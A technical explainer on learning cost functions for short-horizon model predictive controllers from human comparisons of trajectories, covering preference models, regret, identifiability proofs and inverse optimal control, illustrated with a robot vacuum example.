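# Learning cost functions for short-horizon planners from human comparisons of trajectories

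## The planner, its cost function and the people who compare trajectories

Model predictive control (MPC), or receding-horizon control, steers a machine using a model of how the machine moves. The controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again from wherever the machine ends up. It chooses the plan with the lowest cost, so the cost function largely determines how the machine behaves. Engineers normally write this function by hand, but they can also learn it by showing people pairs of trajectories, asking which of the two is better, and fitting a cost function to the answers.

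According to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the planning method was part of the folklore of optimal control and operations research in the 1960s and 1970s, and its name comes from chemical process control. Learning the cost function from human comparisons is much more recent, and it combines control engineering with a line of machine-learning research that has its own vocabulary.

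### One planning cycle

Fink (2021), in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*, sets out the cycle for a machine with a linear model, but the steps are the same for any model:

1. Measure the current state, for example the positions and velocities of a robot's joints.
2. Use the model to predict the states that a candidate sequence of N actions would produce. N is the planning horizon.
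3. Find the sequence with the lowest total cost among those that respect the constraints, such as motor limits and walls.
4. Apply the first action of that sequence and throw the rest away.
5. Measure again and repeat.

The horizon can be very short. The robot arm controller in *Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Tuning of Torque-Level Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) is meant to run 500 times a second, and it plans 20 steps that cover only the next 50 milliseconds.

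The usual cost is quadratic. Write $x_i$ for the predicted state at step $i$, as a deviation from the target, and $u_i$ for the action at that step. The planner minimises

$$J=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\left(x_i^{\top}Qx_i+u_i^{\top}Ru_i\right)+x_N^{\top}Px_N .$$

The term in brackets is the stage cost, which the planner adds at every planned step. The last term is the terminal cost, which it adds once, for the state where the plan ends. Q sets the penalty for being away from the target, and R sets the penalty for effort. Engineers mostly choose diagonal matrices, so that each entry weights a single quantity, such as one joint angle or one motor's torque. A large entry in Q brings the corresponding state to its target faster, and a large R keeps the actions small. Multiplying Q, R and P by ten doesn't change the best plan, because only the ratios between the weights matter. The automatic tuning in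 *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) therefore fixes one entry of Q and searches over the other weights.

P has to account for everything that happens after the plan ends. Ideally, it gives the cost-to-go, which is the lowest total cost that can be incurred from a given state onward. The closer the terminal cost is to the cost-to-go, the shorter the horizon can be without degrading control (*Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control*, 2021). For a linear system with quadratic costs and no constraints, the cost-to-go is also quadratic and can be found by solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation, as Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026). *Real-Time Model Predictive Control Algorithms for Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance* (2026) gives the Riccati solution as the typical choice of P.

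Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner stands one metre from its charging dock. Its state $x$ is the distance left, and its action $u$ is the distance it drives towards the dock in one second, so $x_{i+1}=x_i-u_i$. Let Q = R = 1, P = 0 and N = 2. The lowest-cost plan is to drive half a metre and then stop, because the state after the second step adds nothing to the cost, while driving further would increase it. But the robot never carries out the stop, because after one second it replans from half a metre away and drives another quarter of a metre, and so on. Its distances from the dock are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, although every plan ends in standing still. The path the robot follows under repeated replanning is its closed-loop trajectory, which in general differs from all of the plans.

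With P set to the Riccati solution, about 1.62, even a planner with N = 1 covers 62 per cent of the remaining distance each second, exactly as a planner with an unlimited horizon would. Raising R to 10 and recomputing P reduces this to 27 per cent.

### Why the cost is hard to write down

Suppose the owner wants the vacuum cleaner to cover 40 per cent of the remaining distance each second. With the Riccati terminal cost, the right R is 3.75. Few people would guess that, and a real robot may have a dozen weights and no formula for choosing them. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, identify this as the basic difficulty. The weights affect the behaviour through repeated replanning, so there is often no immediate relation between the two.

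Robot builders report the same problem. In the simulations of *A Modular Residual Learning Framework to Enhance Model-Based Approach for Robust Locomotion* (2025), how well a legged robot under plain MPC tracked its target speed depended on the cost weights. *PRISM* (2026), on two-armed manipulation, describes manual tuning as laborious, hard to reproduce and often good for only one task. Software can search for the weights instead, but somebody has to write the score that the search tries to improve. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), in some applications this only moves the effort from tuning the controller to tuning the objective.

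Most of the direct evidence on how badly people write objectives comes from reinforcement learning, where programs learn behaviour by trial and error. Reinforcement learning maximises rewards, whereas control engineers minimise costs. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) shows that the two formulations are equivalent whenever the total is linear in the stepwise costs, which covers the standard cases. A reward in these papers can be read as a negated cost, and the "value" of a state as its negated cost-to-go.

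Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world in which an agent must drink before it can eat. The task was to keep hunger sated for as many steps as possible, and the reward had only four numbers. Fifty-three per cent of participants wrote a reward whose best policy failed to do this in at least one layout of the grid. One participant's reward made it optimal to stay at the water and drink forever. The main cause was that most participants (83 per cent) graded each situation by how good it was to be in, without thinking through what would happen when an algorithm added up the grades over time. An MPC cost is also a sum over steps, so control engineers could make the same mistake, though no one in the study was tuning a planner.

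Published reward functions can have this problem too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took nine reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and computed the total reward for two trajectories, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total.

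People can see what is wrong there without a formula, which is the argument for using comparisons. Knox and colleagues observe that people find it hard to score trajectories consistently, but that saying which of two is better is "sometimes easy". It is easy with the crash, but probably much harder with two smooth arm motions that differ slightly in jerkiness. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) consider an experienced plant operator who reliably prefers one response of the system to another but could not say formally why. They assume that some fixed preference underlies such choices, whether or not the operator is conscious of it.

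People can also use comparisons to teach behaviour that they can recognise but not perform. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used about an hour of human comparisons to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which it was unclear how to write a reward.

Even people who set reward weights by hand seem to do better when they have comparisons to check them against. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had 11 practitioners tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. All 11 saw 15 pairs of clips, an expert's choice in each pair, and the total reward each clip earned under their current weights. Six also saw a single score for how well their weights agreed with the expert. Agents trained on the rewards of those six landed on the pad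 in 63 per cent of runs, against 20 per cent for the other five. The groups were so small that the size of the gap is very uncertain. It is clearer that tuning by hand takes a lot of work, since participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it.

### From answers to a cost

To learn from comparisons, a program needs an assumption about how a person's choice depends on the cost. Nearly everyone starts from the logistic preference model, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. Let $C(A)$ and $C(B)$ be the total costs of two trajectories. The probability that the person prefers A is

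$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(C(A)-C(B)\right)} .$$

When trajectories A and B have equal costs, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as A's cost falls relative to B's. Chess ratings use the same principle to predict how often one player beats another from the difference between their ratings.

In the vacuum cleaner example, Q = R = 1 and each clip lasts four seconds. In clip A, the robot drives the whole metre to the dock in the first second and stays there. The first second costs 1 for distance and 1 for effort, and the rest cost nothing, so the total is 2. In clip B, the robot never moves, and the distance costs 1 every second, for a total of 4. Under the model, the chance that a rater prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88 per cent.

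Fitting starts from people's answers and searches for the cost function that makes them least surprising. The cross-entropy loss measures this surprise. For each comparison, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. If the model gave clip A a probability of 0.88, the loss is 0.13 when the rater picks A and 2.13 when the rater picks B. Because the loss is large when a confident prediction is wrong, one odd answer can change the fit a lot. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time.

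The scale of the costs made no difference to the planner, but it does here. Multiplying all costs by ten raises the 88 per cent to near certainty, so scale in this model represents how consistent the rater is.

Both clips in the example start a metre from the dock. El Hasnaouy and colleagues insist on a shared starting point because a robot that starts on the dock will look better than one that starts elsewhere, however well the other one drives. Christiano and colleagues could not reset their simulations at will, so their clips generally began from different states, and they accepted that this made the answers harder to interpret.

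Besides comparing trajectories, people can reveal what they want by demonstrating a task, either doing it themselves or guiding the robot through it, or by correcting the robot with a push while it is moving. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices that tend towards low cost but are made from different sets of options. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have produced. In a correction, they are all the pushes the person could have given, and the program must also infer what each push implies for the rest of the motion, typically by bending the planned path smoothly through the new point.

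Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a robot must get to a goal past a rug. The unknown cost has three weights, for going on the rug, for getting it dirty and for reaching the goal. A comparison between a path over the rug and a path around it rules out every cost function that favours the rug, but gives no information about the goal because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug rules out more, including cost functions on which reaching the goal is bad, since the person could have stopped short of it. A correction works like the demonstration but gives no information about the goal, because every corrected path still ends there.

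A demonstration therefore carries more information than a comparison, but the program has to guess which options the person had. If it assumes that people could have moved the arm more gracefully when they could not, it will wrongly infer that they preferred the clumsy motion. Inverse optimal control (IOC), which infers the cost that observed behaviour minimises, is prone to this error. Comparisons avoid it because the options are known, though each answer provides little information.

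### Three lengths

Three lengths, all measured in control steps, are easy to confuse. The planning horizon N is how far the planner looks ahead. The viewing length L is how much of each trajectory the rater sees. The consequence span H is how long the behaviour has effects that people care about. For the vacuum cleaner, with one step per second, N was 2 and L was 4. If its owner wants it charged by morning, eight hours later, H is 28,800.

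These numbers need not be equal. Christiano and colleagues showed clips of one to two seconds. A clip that long of the arm with the 50-millisecond horizon would span at least twenty horizons. Krupa and colleagues, who fit MPC costs with the logistic model, used ten steps for both N and L in one experiment and then ran the controller for thirty.

The choice of L can reverse the model's prediction. Cutting the two vacuum-cleaner clips to their first second changes the total costs to 2 for driving and 1 for sitting still, so the model gives driving only a 27 per cent chance of being preferred. A real rater may well know what a dock is for and still prefer driving. That rater is judging something other than the cost within the clip, perhaps regret, which is how far the choices fall short of optimal ones when later consequences are included.

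Whether the comparisons determine the cost is therefore a separate question from whether the learned cost makes a short-horizon planner behave well. A planner acts the same when all its costs are multiplied by ten, so comparisons could leave that factor undetermined without doing harm. Conversely, the vacuum cleaner never moves if it has exactly the right stage cost but N = 1 and P = 0, because driving takes effort now and its benefit comes only after the plan has ended.

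## Proofs about what comparisons reveal of a cost function

A cost function is identifiable from comparisons if it is the only one that would fit unlimited answers. Engineers rarely need to identify it exactly, because many cost functions lead to the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes a data source by the set of cost functions that would produce exactly the same answers. The data are good enough for a purpose if every cost function in that set serves the purpose equally well.

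Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to behaviour in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They assume a data set that contains every possible pair of segments of a given length, each repeated infinitely many times, with answers that a preference model generates from a true reward function. They call the preference model identifiable if every reward function that best fits the answers has the same optimal policies as the true one. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and it is optimal if no other policy does better from any state. Both papers deal with planners that look ahead without limit, so their results need some adapting for MPC, where the horizon N is fixed.

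### What cancels out of a comparison

Under the logistic model, the probability of each answer depends only on the difference $C(A)-C(B)$, so anything that adds the same amount to both costs has no effect on the data.

One such thing is a constant $k$ added to the cost of every step. If both trajectories have L steps,

$$\left(C(A)+Lk\right)-\left(C(B)+Lk\right)=C(A)-C(B).$$

A planner with a fixed horizon $N$ does not need $k$ either, because the constant adds $Nk$ to the cost of every candidate plan and so does not change which plan has the lowest cost.

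Adding a constant to the cost of every second does matter when a task can end early. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner incurs a cost of 1 for every second until it docks, and docking ends the task. It minimises its total cost by docking quickly. If 2 is subtracted from the cost of every second, each second before docking has a cost of −1, and the robot minimises its total cost by never docking. Comparisons of equally long clips from before docking fit both cost functions equally well. The quadratic cost avoids this problem because it is zero when the machine rests at its target, so no constant can be added. A neural network trained as a cost function does not have this constraint.

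Any function $b$ of the starting state also cancels, provided that both trajectories start from the same state $x_0$:

$$\left(C(A)+b(x_0)\right)-\left(C(B)+b(x_0)\right)=C(A)-C(B).$$

This is harmless for MPC, because the controller only compares plans that start from the state it has just measured. But it limits what can be learned from short clips. In the quadratic cost, the term $x_0^{\top}Qx_0$ depends only on the start. If clips last one step and P = 0, no other term contains Q, so the answers carry no information about Q. A planner with N = 1 and P = 0 does not need Q, but one with a longer horizon does.

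Finally, the scale of the costs disappears if the rater never makes a mistake. For any positive number $a$,

$$a\,C(A)<a\,C(B)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad C(A)<C(B).$$

This case is relevant to MPC because El Hasnaouy and colleagues describe the true preference as a fixed yes-or-no function, even though they fit a logistic curve to it. If some set of weights predicts all the answers correctly, multiplying those weights by ever larger factors makes the predictions more confident and keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss. The penalty they add on large weights stops this growth and so sets the scale of the weights, which doesn't affect the planner's choices.

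### From answers to weights

The terms that don't cancel can be enough to determine the weights. Under the logistic model, the log-odds of preferring clip A to clip B, $\log(\Pr(A)/\Pr(B))$, equal $C(B)-C(A)$. The quadratic cost is linear in Q, R and P, so each pair of clips gives one linear equation in these weights.

Take the four-second clips of the vacuum cleaner again, with P = 0. Clip A, in which the robot drives the whole metre at once, costs $Q+R$. Clip B, in which it never moves, costs $4Q$. In a further clip, D, it drives half a metre in each of the first two seconds, which costs $1.25Q+0.5R$. If 88 per cent of answers favour A over B and 44 per cent favour A over D, then

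$$3Q-R=2,\qquad 0.25Q-0.5R=-0.25,$$

and the only solution is Q = R = 1.

In general, the differences between paired clips must span every direction in the space of weights, a condition that *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) cites as the usual one for linear models. Determining a dozen unknown weights requires at least a dozen pairs whose differences are linearly independent. If a robot's wrist moves identically in both clips of every pair, the weight on the wrist stays unknown, however many people answer.

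A rater who never errs supplies inequalities where the logistic rater supplies equations. Preferring A to B shows that R is less than 3Q, and preferring D to A shows that R is more than half of Q. More clips narrow the range. Suppose the robot in clip D drives $s$ metres in the first second and the rest in the second. Clips A and D then cost the same when

$$\frac{R}{Q}=\frac{1-s}{2s}.$$

With Q = R, the rater prefers A when $s$ is below a third and D when it is above. The value of $s$ at which the preference flips gives the exact ratio of Q to R, which is all the planner needs. This works because $s$ can vary continuously and the cost is quadratic. With only a few possible actions, or when chance is involved, even error-free answers may not determine the best behaviour.

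### Partial return and regret

So far the rater has judged only the costs inside the clip. For a segment $\sigma$ with L steps and stage cost $c$, these add up to

$$C(\sigma)=\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}c(x_i,u_i),$$

and the partial return is $-C(\sigma)$. Knox and colleagues illustrate what this leaves out with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. Only the scrape costs anything within the clip, so a rater who judges by partial return prefers the car that is about to crash.

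Regret takes the future into account. Write $W(x)$ for the cost-to-go from state $x$. When the outcomes of actions are certain,

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma)=C(\sigma)+W(x_L)-W(x_0).$$

A clip's regret is the cost incurred during the clip plus the minimum possible cost from its final state onward, minus the minimum possible cost from its starting state onward. Regret is zero if every action in the clip was optimal and positive otherwise. The regret model replaces cost with regret in the logistic formula.

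For one-second clips of the vacuum cleaner, the partial-return model gave driving to the dock a 27 per cent chance of being preferred to sitting still. The cost-to-go is 1.62 one metre from the dock and 0 at the dock, so driving has a regret of 2 + 0 − 1.62 = 0.38, and sitting still has a regret of 1 + 1.62 − 1.62 = 1. The regret model gives driving a 65 per cent chance of being preferred.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that $W(x_0)$ cancels when two clips share a starting state. The comparison then depends only on each clip's $C(\sigma)+W(x_L)$, which is exactly how an MPC planner with N = L and an ideal terminal cost scores a plan. If both clips also run to the end of the task, $W(x_L)$ is zero and the regret model reduces to partial return.

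Chance complicates this, because a good decision can turn out badly. Knox and colleagues remove luck by scoring each action by its expected consequences. Let $q(x,u)$ be the expected total cost of taking action $u$ in state $x$ and acting optimally from then on. Then

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}\left[q(x_i,u_i)-W(x_i)\right].$$

Under this definition, buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even in the clip where the ticket wins.

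### Where partial return fails to identify the best behaviour

Knox and colleagues prove that partial return fails when raters make no mistakes, when a task can take different numbers of steps, or when segments have one step and the discount factor is unknown.

In their main example with raters who make no mistakes, an agent chooses once between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky action that gives a reward of either −10 or $r_{\text{win}}$, with equal probability. A rater who compares one-step clips by partial return ranks a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, for any positive $r_{\text{win}}$. But the risky action is worth 0.5 on average if $r_{\text{win}}$ is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so it is better than the safe action only in the first case. Because the rater's answers are the same in both cases, no amount of this data can show which action is better.

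Logistic noise would break the tie in principle, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the prize. With a prize of 11, about one answer in 60,000 would favour the safe action over the win, and with a prize of 9, about one in 8,000. Nobody will collect enough answers to measure that difference. It would be easier to measure with less consistent raters. If their answers followed the same formula with all rewards divided by ten, they would prefer the win to the safe action 75 per cent of the time with the larger prize and 71 per cent with the smaller. But the experimenter would not know how consistent they were, and would have to compare the observed percentage with how often they prefer the safe action to the loss, which would be 73 per cent of the time. Telling these percentages apart reliably would take several thousand answers for each pair.

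The failure can also occur without chance, as a deterministic example by Knox and colleagues shows. In a version with made-up numbers, a robot can finish its task in one step at a cost of 10 or take a two-step detour. The detour costs less in total (8) if each of its steps costs 4, and more (12) if each costs 6. In one-step clips, a faultless rater prefers a step of the detour to the direct exit in both cases, so the comparisons don't reveal which route costs less. Longer clips don't remove the problem, because for any fixed clip length there is a task with a detour one step longer than the clip.

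The constant $k$ causes trouble when tasks vary in length, and noise in the answers does not solve the problem. In the grid worlds that Knox and colleagues tested, where an episode ends at a goal, learning from partial return performed catastrophically unless they corrected for the constant. They suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often make every task run for a fixed number of steps.

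Skalse and colleagues prove that logistic comparisons of partial returns determine the reward of every step that can occur. This is consistent with the result for equally long clips, because their theorem also allows clips of unequal length, for which the constant $k$ does not cancel. One such comparison is between a single step and an empty clip, but it is hard to see how a rater could judge whether one second of driving is better than no clip at all. It would be more practical to include equally long clips in which the task ends partway through. If steps after the end have zero cost, $k$ is added only to the steps before it, so comparing clips that end at different times reveals its value.

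The failure with one-step segments concerns the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. In a one-step segment, $t$ is always 0, so the answers are the same for every $\gamma$, even though the best behaviour may depend on $\gamma$. Suppose an agent can accept a penalty of 10 now to avoid a penalty of 1 in every later step. Avoiding the later penalties is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 19 when it is 0.95, so the agent should accept the immediate penalty only in the second case. The standard MPC objective has no discount factor, and the engineer chooses the horizon $N$ instead of learning it. But the difficulty is the same, since one-step segments contain no information about how much the distant future should count.

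### Why regret-based answers identify the best behaviour

In the gamble, a rater who judges by regret gives different answers for the two prizes. With a prize of 11, both clips of the risky action have zero regret, so the rater prefers even the loss to the safe action. With a prize of 9, the rater prefers the safe action even to the win. Knox and colleagues prove that this holds in general, and the proof is short:

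1. A reward function that minimises the loss on unlimited data must reproduce the true probability of every answer.
2. It must therefore rank all segments by regret in the same order as the true reward function.
3. The lowest possible regret is zero, and only segments made up entirely of optimal actions achieve it. The segments at the top of the ranking are thus exactly the optimal ones.
4. Because the data include every segment, the top of the ranking shows which actions are optimal in each state.
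5. The optimal policies are those that use only these actions, so the learned and the true reward functions have the same ones.

The proof holds for any rater who picks the segment with lower regret more than half the time, including one who always does, so the noise need not be logistic. It also covers an unknown discount factor and tasks of varying length. If the answers follow the logistic formula, their frequencies also determine the size of each regret, which is enough to rank all policies, not just find the best one.

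The proof assumes unlimited data covering every pair, which is a standard idealisation. Its assumption about the rater is more demanding. Because the proof takes all its information from the top of the ranking, the rater must know which clips are optimal, and that requires knowing how the machine moves and what will happen after the clip ends. *SP3O* (2026) raises this objection and proposes a preference model between partial return and regret. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is less plausible for raters with little expertise, and compare it to the usual assumption that people can demonstrate a task nearly optimally. They also doubt that people always prefer a good decision to a lucky outcome, and think that training or the wording of the question could shift this preference in either direction. The theorem does not depend on their own human data, which favoured regret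 over partial return.

The theorem guarantees only that learning adds no error beyond the operator's own. If an operator wrongly believes that a slow approach to the dock is optimal, learning from unlimited answers will yield a cost function for which the slow approach is optimal.

Regret-based answers also lack some information that answers based on partial return contain. If the learned rewards for the gamble are 1 and 0 instead of the true 11 and −10, the average is still 0.5, so every regret and every answer stays the same. But if the chance of winning then drops to 40 per cent, the true average falls to −1.6 while the average under the learned rewards is 0.4, and the agent keeps gambling. A rater who judged by partial return would have exposed the error by ranking the loss below the safe action.

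Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an algorithm learns only from quantities that depend on expected future reward, such as regret, the reward it learns can be arbitrarily wrong wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. Their result requires rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to, so it does not apply directly to an MPC stage cost that depends only on the current state and action. Still, a guarantee about optimal policies holds only for one set of dynamics, and the real robot's dynamics will differ slightly from those of the simulation in which the cost was learned.

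### How much different comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited comparisons leave undetermined about a cost function, assuming that raters judge by partial return and that the discount factor is known. In the table, a lottery is a choice between two probability distributions over trajectories. The costs of steps that can never occur are always undetermined, so the table omits them.

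| What the rater compares | Answers | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length, from any state | Logistic | Nothing |
| Full trajectories | Logistic | Potential shaping |
| Clips of any length, from any state | Faultless | At least the scale; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of single-step rewards and leaves zero at zero |
| Full trajectories | Faultless | At least the scale and potential shaping; the exact answer is open |
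| Lotteries over full trajectories | Faultless | The scale and potential shaping |

Potential shaping means choosing a number $\Phi(x)$ for each state and adding $\gamma\Phi(x_{i+1})-\Phi(x_i)$ to the cost of each step. Without discounting, the additions along a trajectory telescope:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}\left[\Phi(x_{i+1})-\Phi(x_i)\right]=\Phi(x_L)-\Phi(x_0).$$

If all trajectories end in the same place, or go on forever with discounting, shaping changes a trajectory's total cost by an amount that depends only on its starting state. Comparisons from a shared start then cannot detect the change. In the table, full trajectories may begin from different states, so $\Phi$ must have the same value at every possible start for comparisons not to detect the change. Shaping never changes which policy is optimal, but for a planner that stops after N steps, $\Phi(x_N)$ is an extra terminal cost and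 can change the plan.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, a positive scale factor, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average reward. Many more changes preserve the optimal policies but not the full ranking.

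A rater who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't, because the logistic model ties the frequency of mistakes to the size of the difference, whereas faultless answers give only the order. This depends on the noise having precisely the assumed form, as Skalse and colleagues stress, and on seeing each pair many times. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real data sets usually contain one answer per pair, from which a frequency can't be recovered. A model with few weights can get around this by pooling answers across pairs, but then it relies even more heavily on the logistic formula. In Whitfill and Slocum's example from language models, nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the frequencies are about the same even though the medical choice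 matters more.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, even error-free ones, can always find the language model a person would like best, because the comparisons don't show how much an improvement on one prompt matters relative to an improvement on another. Asking how much money each improvement is worth solves the problem in theory. In MPC, a starting state plays the role of a prompt. A planner finds the best plan for each state separately, so it doesn't have to make trade-offs between states. But if the cost function has too few weights to match the rater's preferences in every state, fitting it requires a worse match in some states to get a better one in others, and the comparisons don't show which states matter more.

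For the gamble, a simpler remedy is to use the lotteries in the table. The experimenter can describe the risky action with its odds rather than show a win or a loss, and ask whether the rater would take it. The answer is different for prizes of 9 and 11.

### Acting on an incomplete answer

If several cost functions still fit, most learning methods return one of them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping the whole set and choosing the action whose worst loss over the set is smallest. Suppose we know only that the prize in the gamble lies between 0 and 11. The safe action then loses at most 0.5 compared with the better action, while the risky one can lose 5, so the safe action is the robust choice. The worst loss also indicates whether the comparisons were informative enough. If a loss of 0.5 is too large, the engineer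 needs to ask more or different questions.

All these results assume that the rater has a single cost in mind and can always choose. Drago and colleagues instead allow raters to have several objectives and to call two trajectories equal, or incomparable if, for instance, one is faster and the other safer. Raters are more likely to answer "incomparable" when the objectives disagree more. With unlimited and sufficiently varied data, one objective is fully determined, and two are determined except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers. The pairs must also be more varied than for a single linear cost. With a dozen features, they must supply at least 78 distinct differences instead of 12.

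The comparisons determine the sum of the objectives in every case, and therefore the behaviour that is best for that sum. An MPC controller that minimises one total cost needs only this sum. An operator who later wants to give safety more weight would need the separate objectives, which the comparisons cannot determine when there are three or more.

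## Proofs about what a replanning controller's actions reveal

Inverse optimal control uses the actions of a person or controller that already behaves well, rather than comparisons. Bellman and Kalaba solved a few simple cases in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963). A year later, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman considered a linear system whose controller multiplies the state by fixed numbers, called gains. He worked out when such a controller is optimal for at least one quadratic cost.

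The return difference measures how strongly feedback suppresses disturbances of a given frequency. A stable controller is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if the magnitude of its return difference is at least one at every frequency. A controller that amplifies disturbances at even one frequency therefore cannot be optimal for any such cost.

This result is for continuous time and an unlimited horizon. For controllers that act in steps, the letter *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* (1977) gives a separate criterion, and the robot vacuum cleaner shows why one is needed. If the robot adjusts its speed continuously in proportion to the distance left, it is optimal for some quadratic cost whatever the constant of proportionality. If it instead acts once a second and covers a fraction $g$ of the distance, it reaches the dock for any $g$ between 0 and 2,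 but above 1 it overshoots, and no quadratic cost makes that optimal. For $g$ between 0 and 1, exactly one ratio of weights fits:

$$\frac{Q}{R}=\frac{g^2}{1-g}.$$

With $g=0.4$ and Q = 1, this gives the R of 3.75 that the owner needed earlier.

With more state variables, many costs usually lead to the same controller, because a machine with one motor and $n$ state variables has only $n$ gains, while a symmetric matrix Q has $n(n+1)/2$ entries. *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (Casti, 1980) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for two costs to give the same controller.

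### Each action comes from a different plan

Suppose the vacuum cleaner plans two steps ahead. For each step, its cost is a weight $w$ times the squared distance left after the step, plus the squared effort. This is the usual quadratic cost with Q = P = $w$ and R = 1. If $w=1$, the best plan is to cover 60 per cent of the distance in the first second and 50 per cent of what remains in the next.

If the robot carries out the whole plan, an observer who knows R can work out the other weights. Of these, only the terminal weight P affects the last step, where the gain is $P/(1+P)$, so a gain of 0.5 means P = 1. The first gain is then $(Q+0.5)/(1.5+Q)$, so a value of 0.6 means Q = 1.

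If the robot replans once a second, the observer never sees the second step of any plan, because each new plan starts again by covering 60 per cent of the remaining distance. However long the observer watches, that percentage is the only number to learn from.

Much of the theory of inverse optimal control with a finite horizon relies on gains that change as the end of the plan approaches. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) points out that methods built for a constant gain don't apply there. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the observer already knows the state and terminal weights, the full history of the gains determines R uniquely unless some fixed combination of the motors' commands is always zero. According to *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear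 Quadratic Regulation* (2026), enough variation in the gains also makes it possible to separate the machine's own dynamics from the effect of the controller. However, an unconstrained replanning controller with fixed dynamics, cost and horizon applies the same gain at every step.

### How many weights the actions can determine

Earlier methods for inverse MPC find a cost that reproduces the observed actions, but they don't establish whether it is the only one. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, address this question for a linear machine with $n$ state variables, $m$ motors and no constraints. The observer knows the dynamics and the planning horizon N, and sees K states together with the action that the controller took in each. The stage cost is

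$$\tfrac12x^{\top}Qx+\tfrac12u^{\top}Ru+q^{\top}x+r^{\top}u,$$

where $x$ is the state after the action. The linear terms $q$ and $r$ are an addition to the usual quadratic cost. They can favour a resting place other than the target, or make it cheaper to push in one direction than in the other. Jin and colleagues fix the scale of the cost by requiring the diagonal entries of R to add up to 1.

In this setting, the first action of the best plan is always

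$$u=Mx+b.$$

The matrix $M$ and the vector $b$ depend on the cost, the dynamics and the horizon, but not on the current state. This leads to two limits on the number $p$ of unknowns in the cost:

$$p\le Km\qquad\text{and}\qquad p\le m(n+1).$$

The first limit holds because $K$ actions supply only $Km$ numbers, so more observations can overcome it. The second holds because every action comes from the same $M$ and $b$, which together have $m(n+1)$ entries. If the cost has more than $m(n+1)$ unknowns, a continuous map from those unknowns to the entries of $M$ and $b$ cannot be one-to-one, so some different costs must produce the same controller. Without linear terms, $b$ is zero and the limit falls to $mn$.

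Even the vacuum cleaner's cost can exceed this limit. If R = 1 but Q, $q$ and $r$ are all unknown, there are three unknowns and only two numbers, $M$ and $b$. For an arm with seven joints, the state has seven angles and seven velocities, so $mn=98$. After fixing the scale, full symmetric matrices Q and R have 132 unknown entries, which is over the limit, while diagonal ones have only 20. Choosing diagonal weights, as is usual, therefore helps with learning too, although meeting the limit doesn't guarantee that the actions determine the cost.

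Jin and colleagues also give an exact test for whether the true cost is identifiable. A candidate cost fits an observed action if some optimal plan under that cost starts with that action. The true cost is identifiable if and only if no other candidate fits all the observations. The conditions are polynomial equations in the unknown weights and the unseen actions in each plan, so when only finitely many candidates fit, software can list them.

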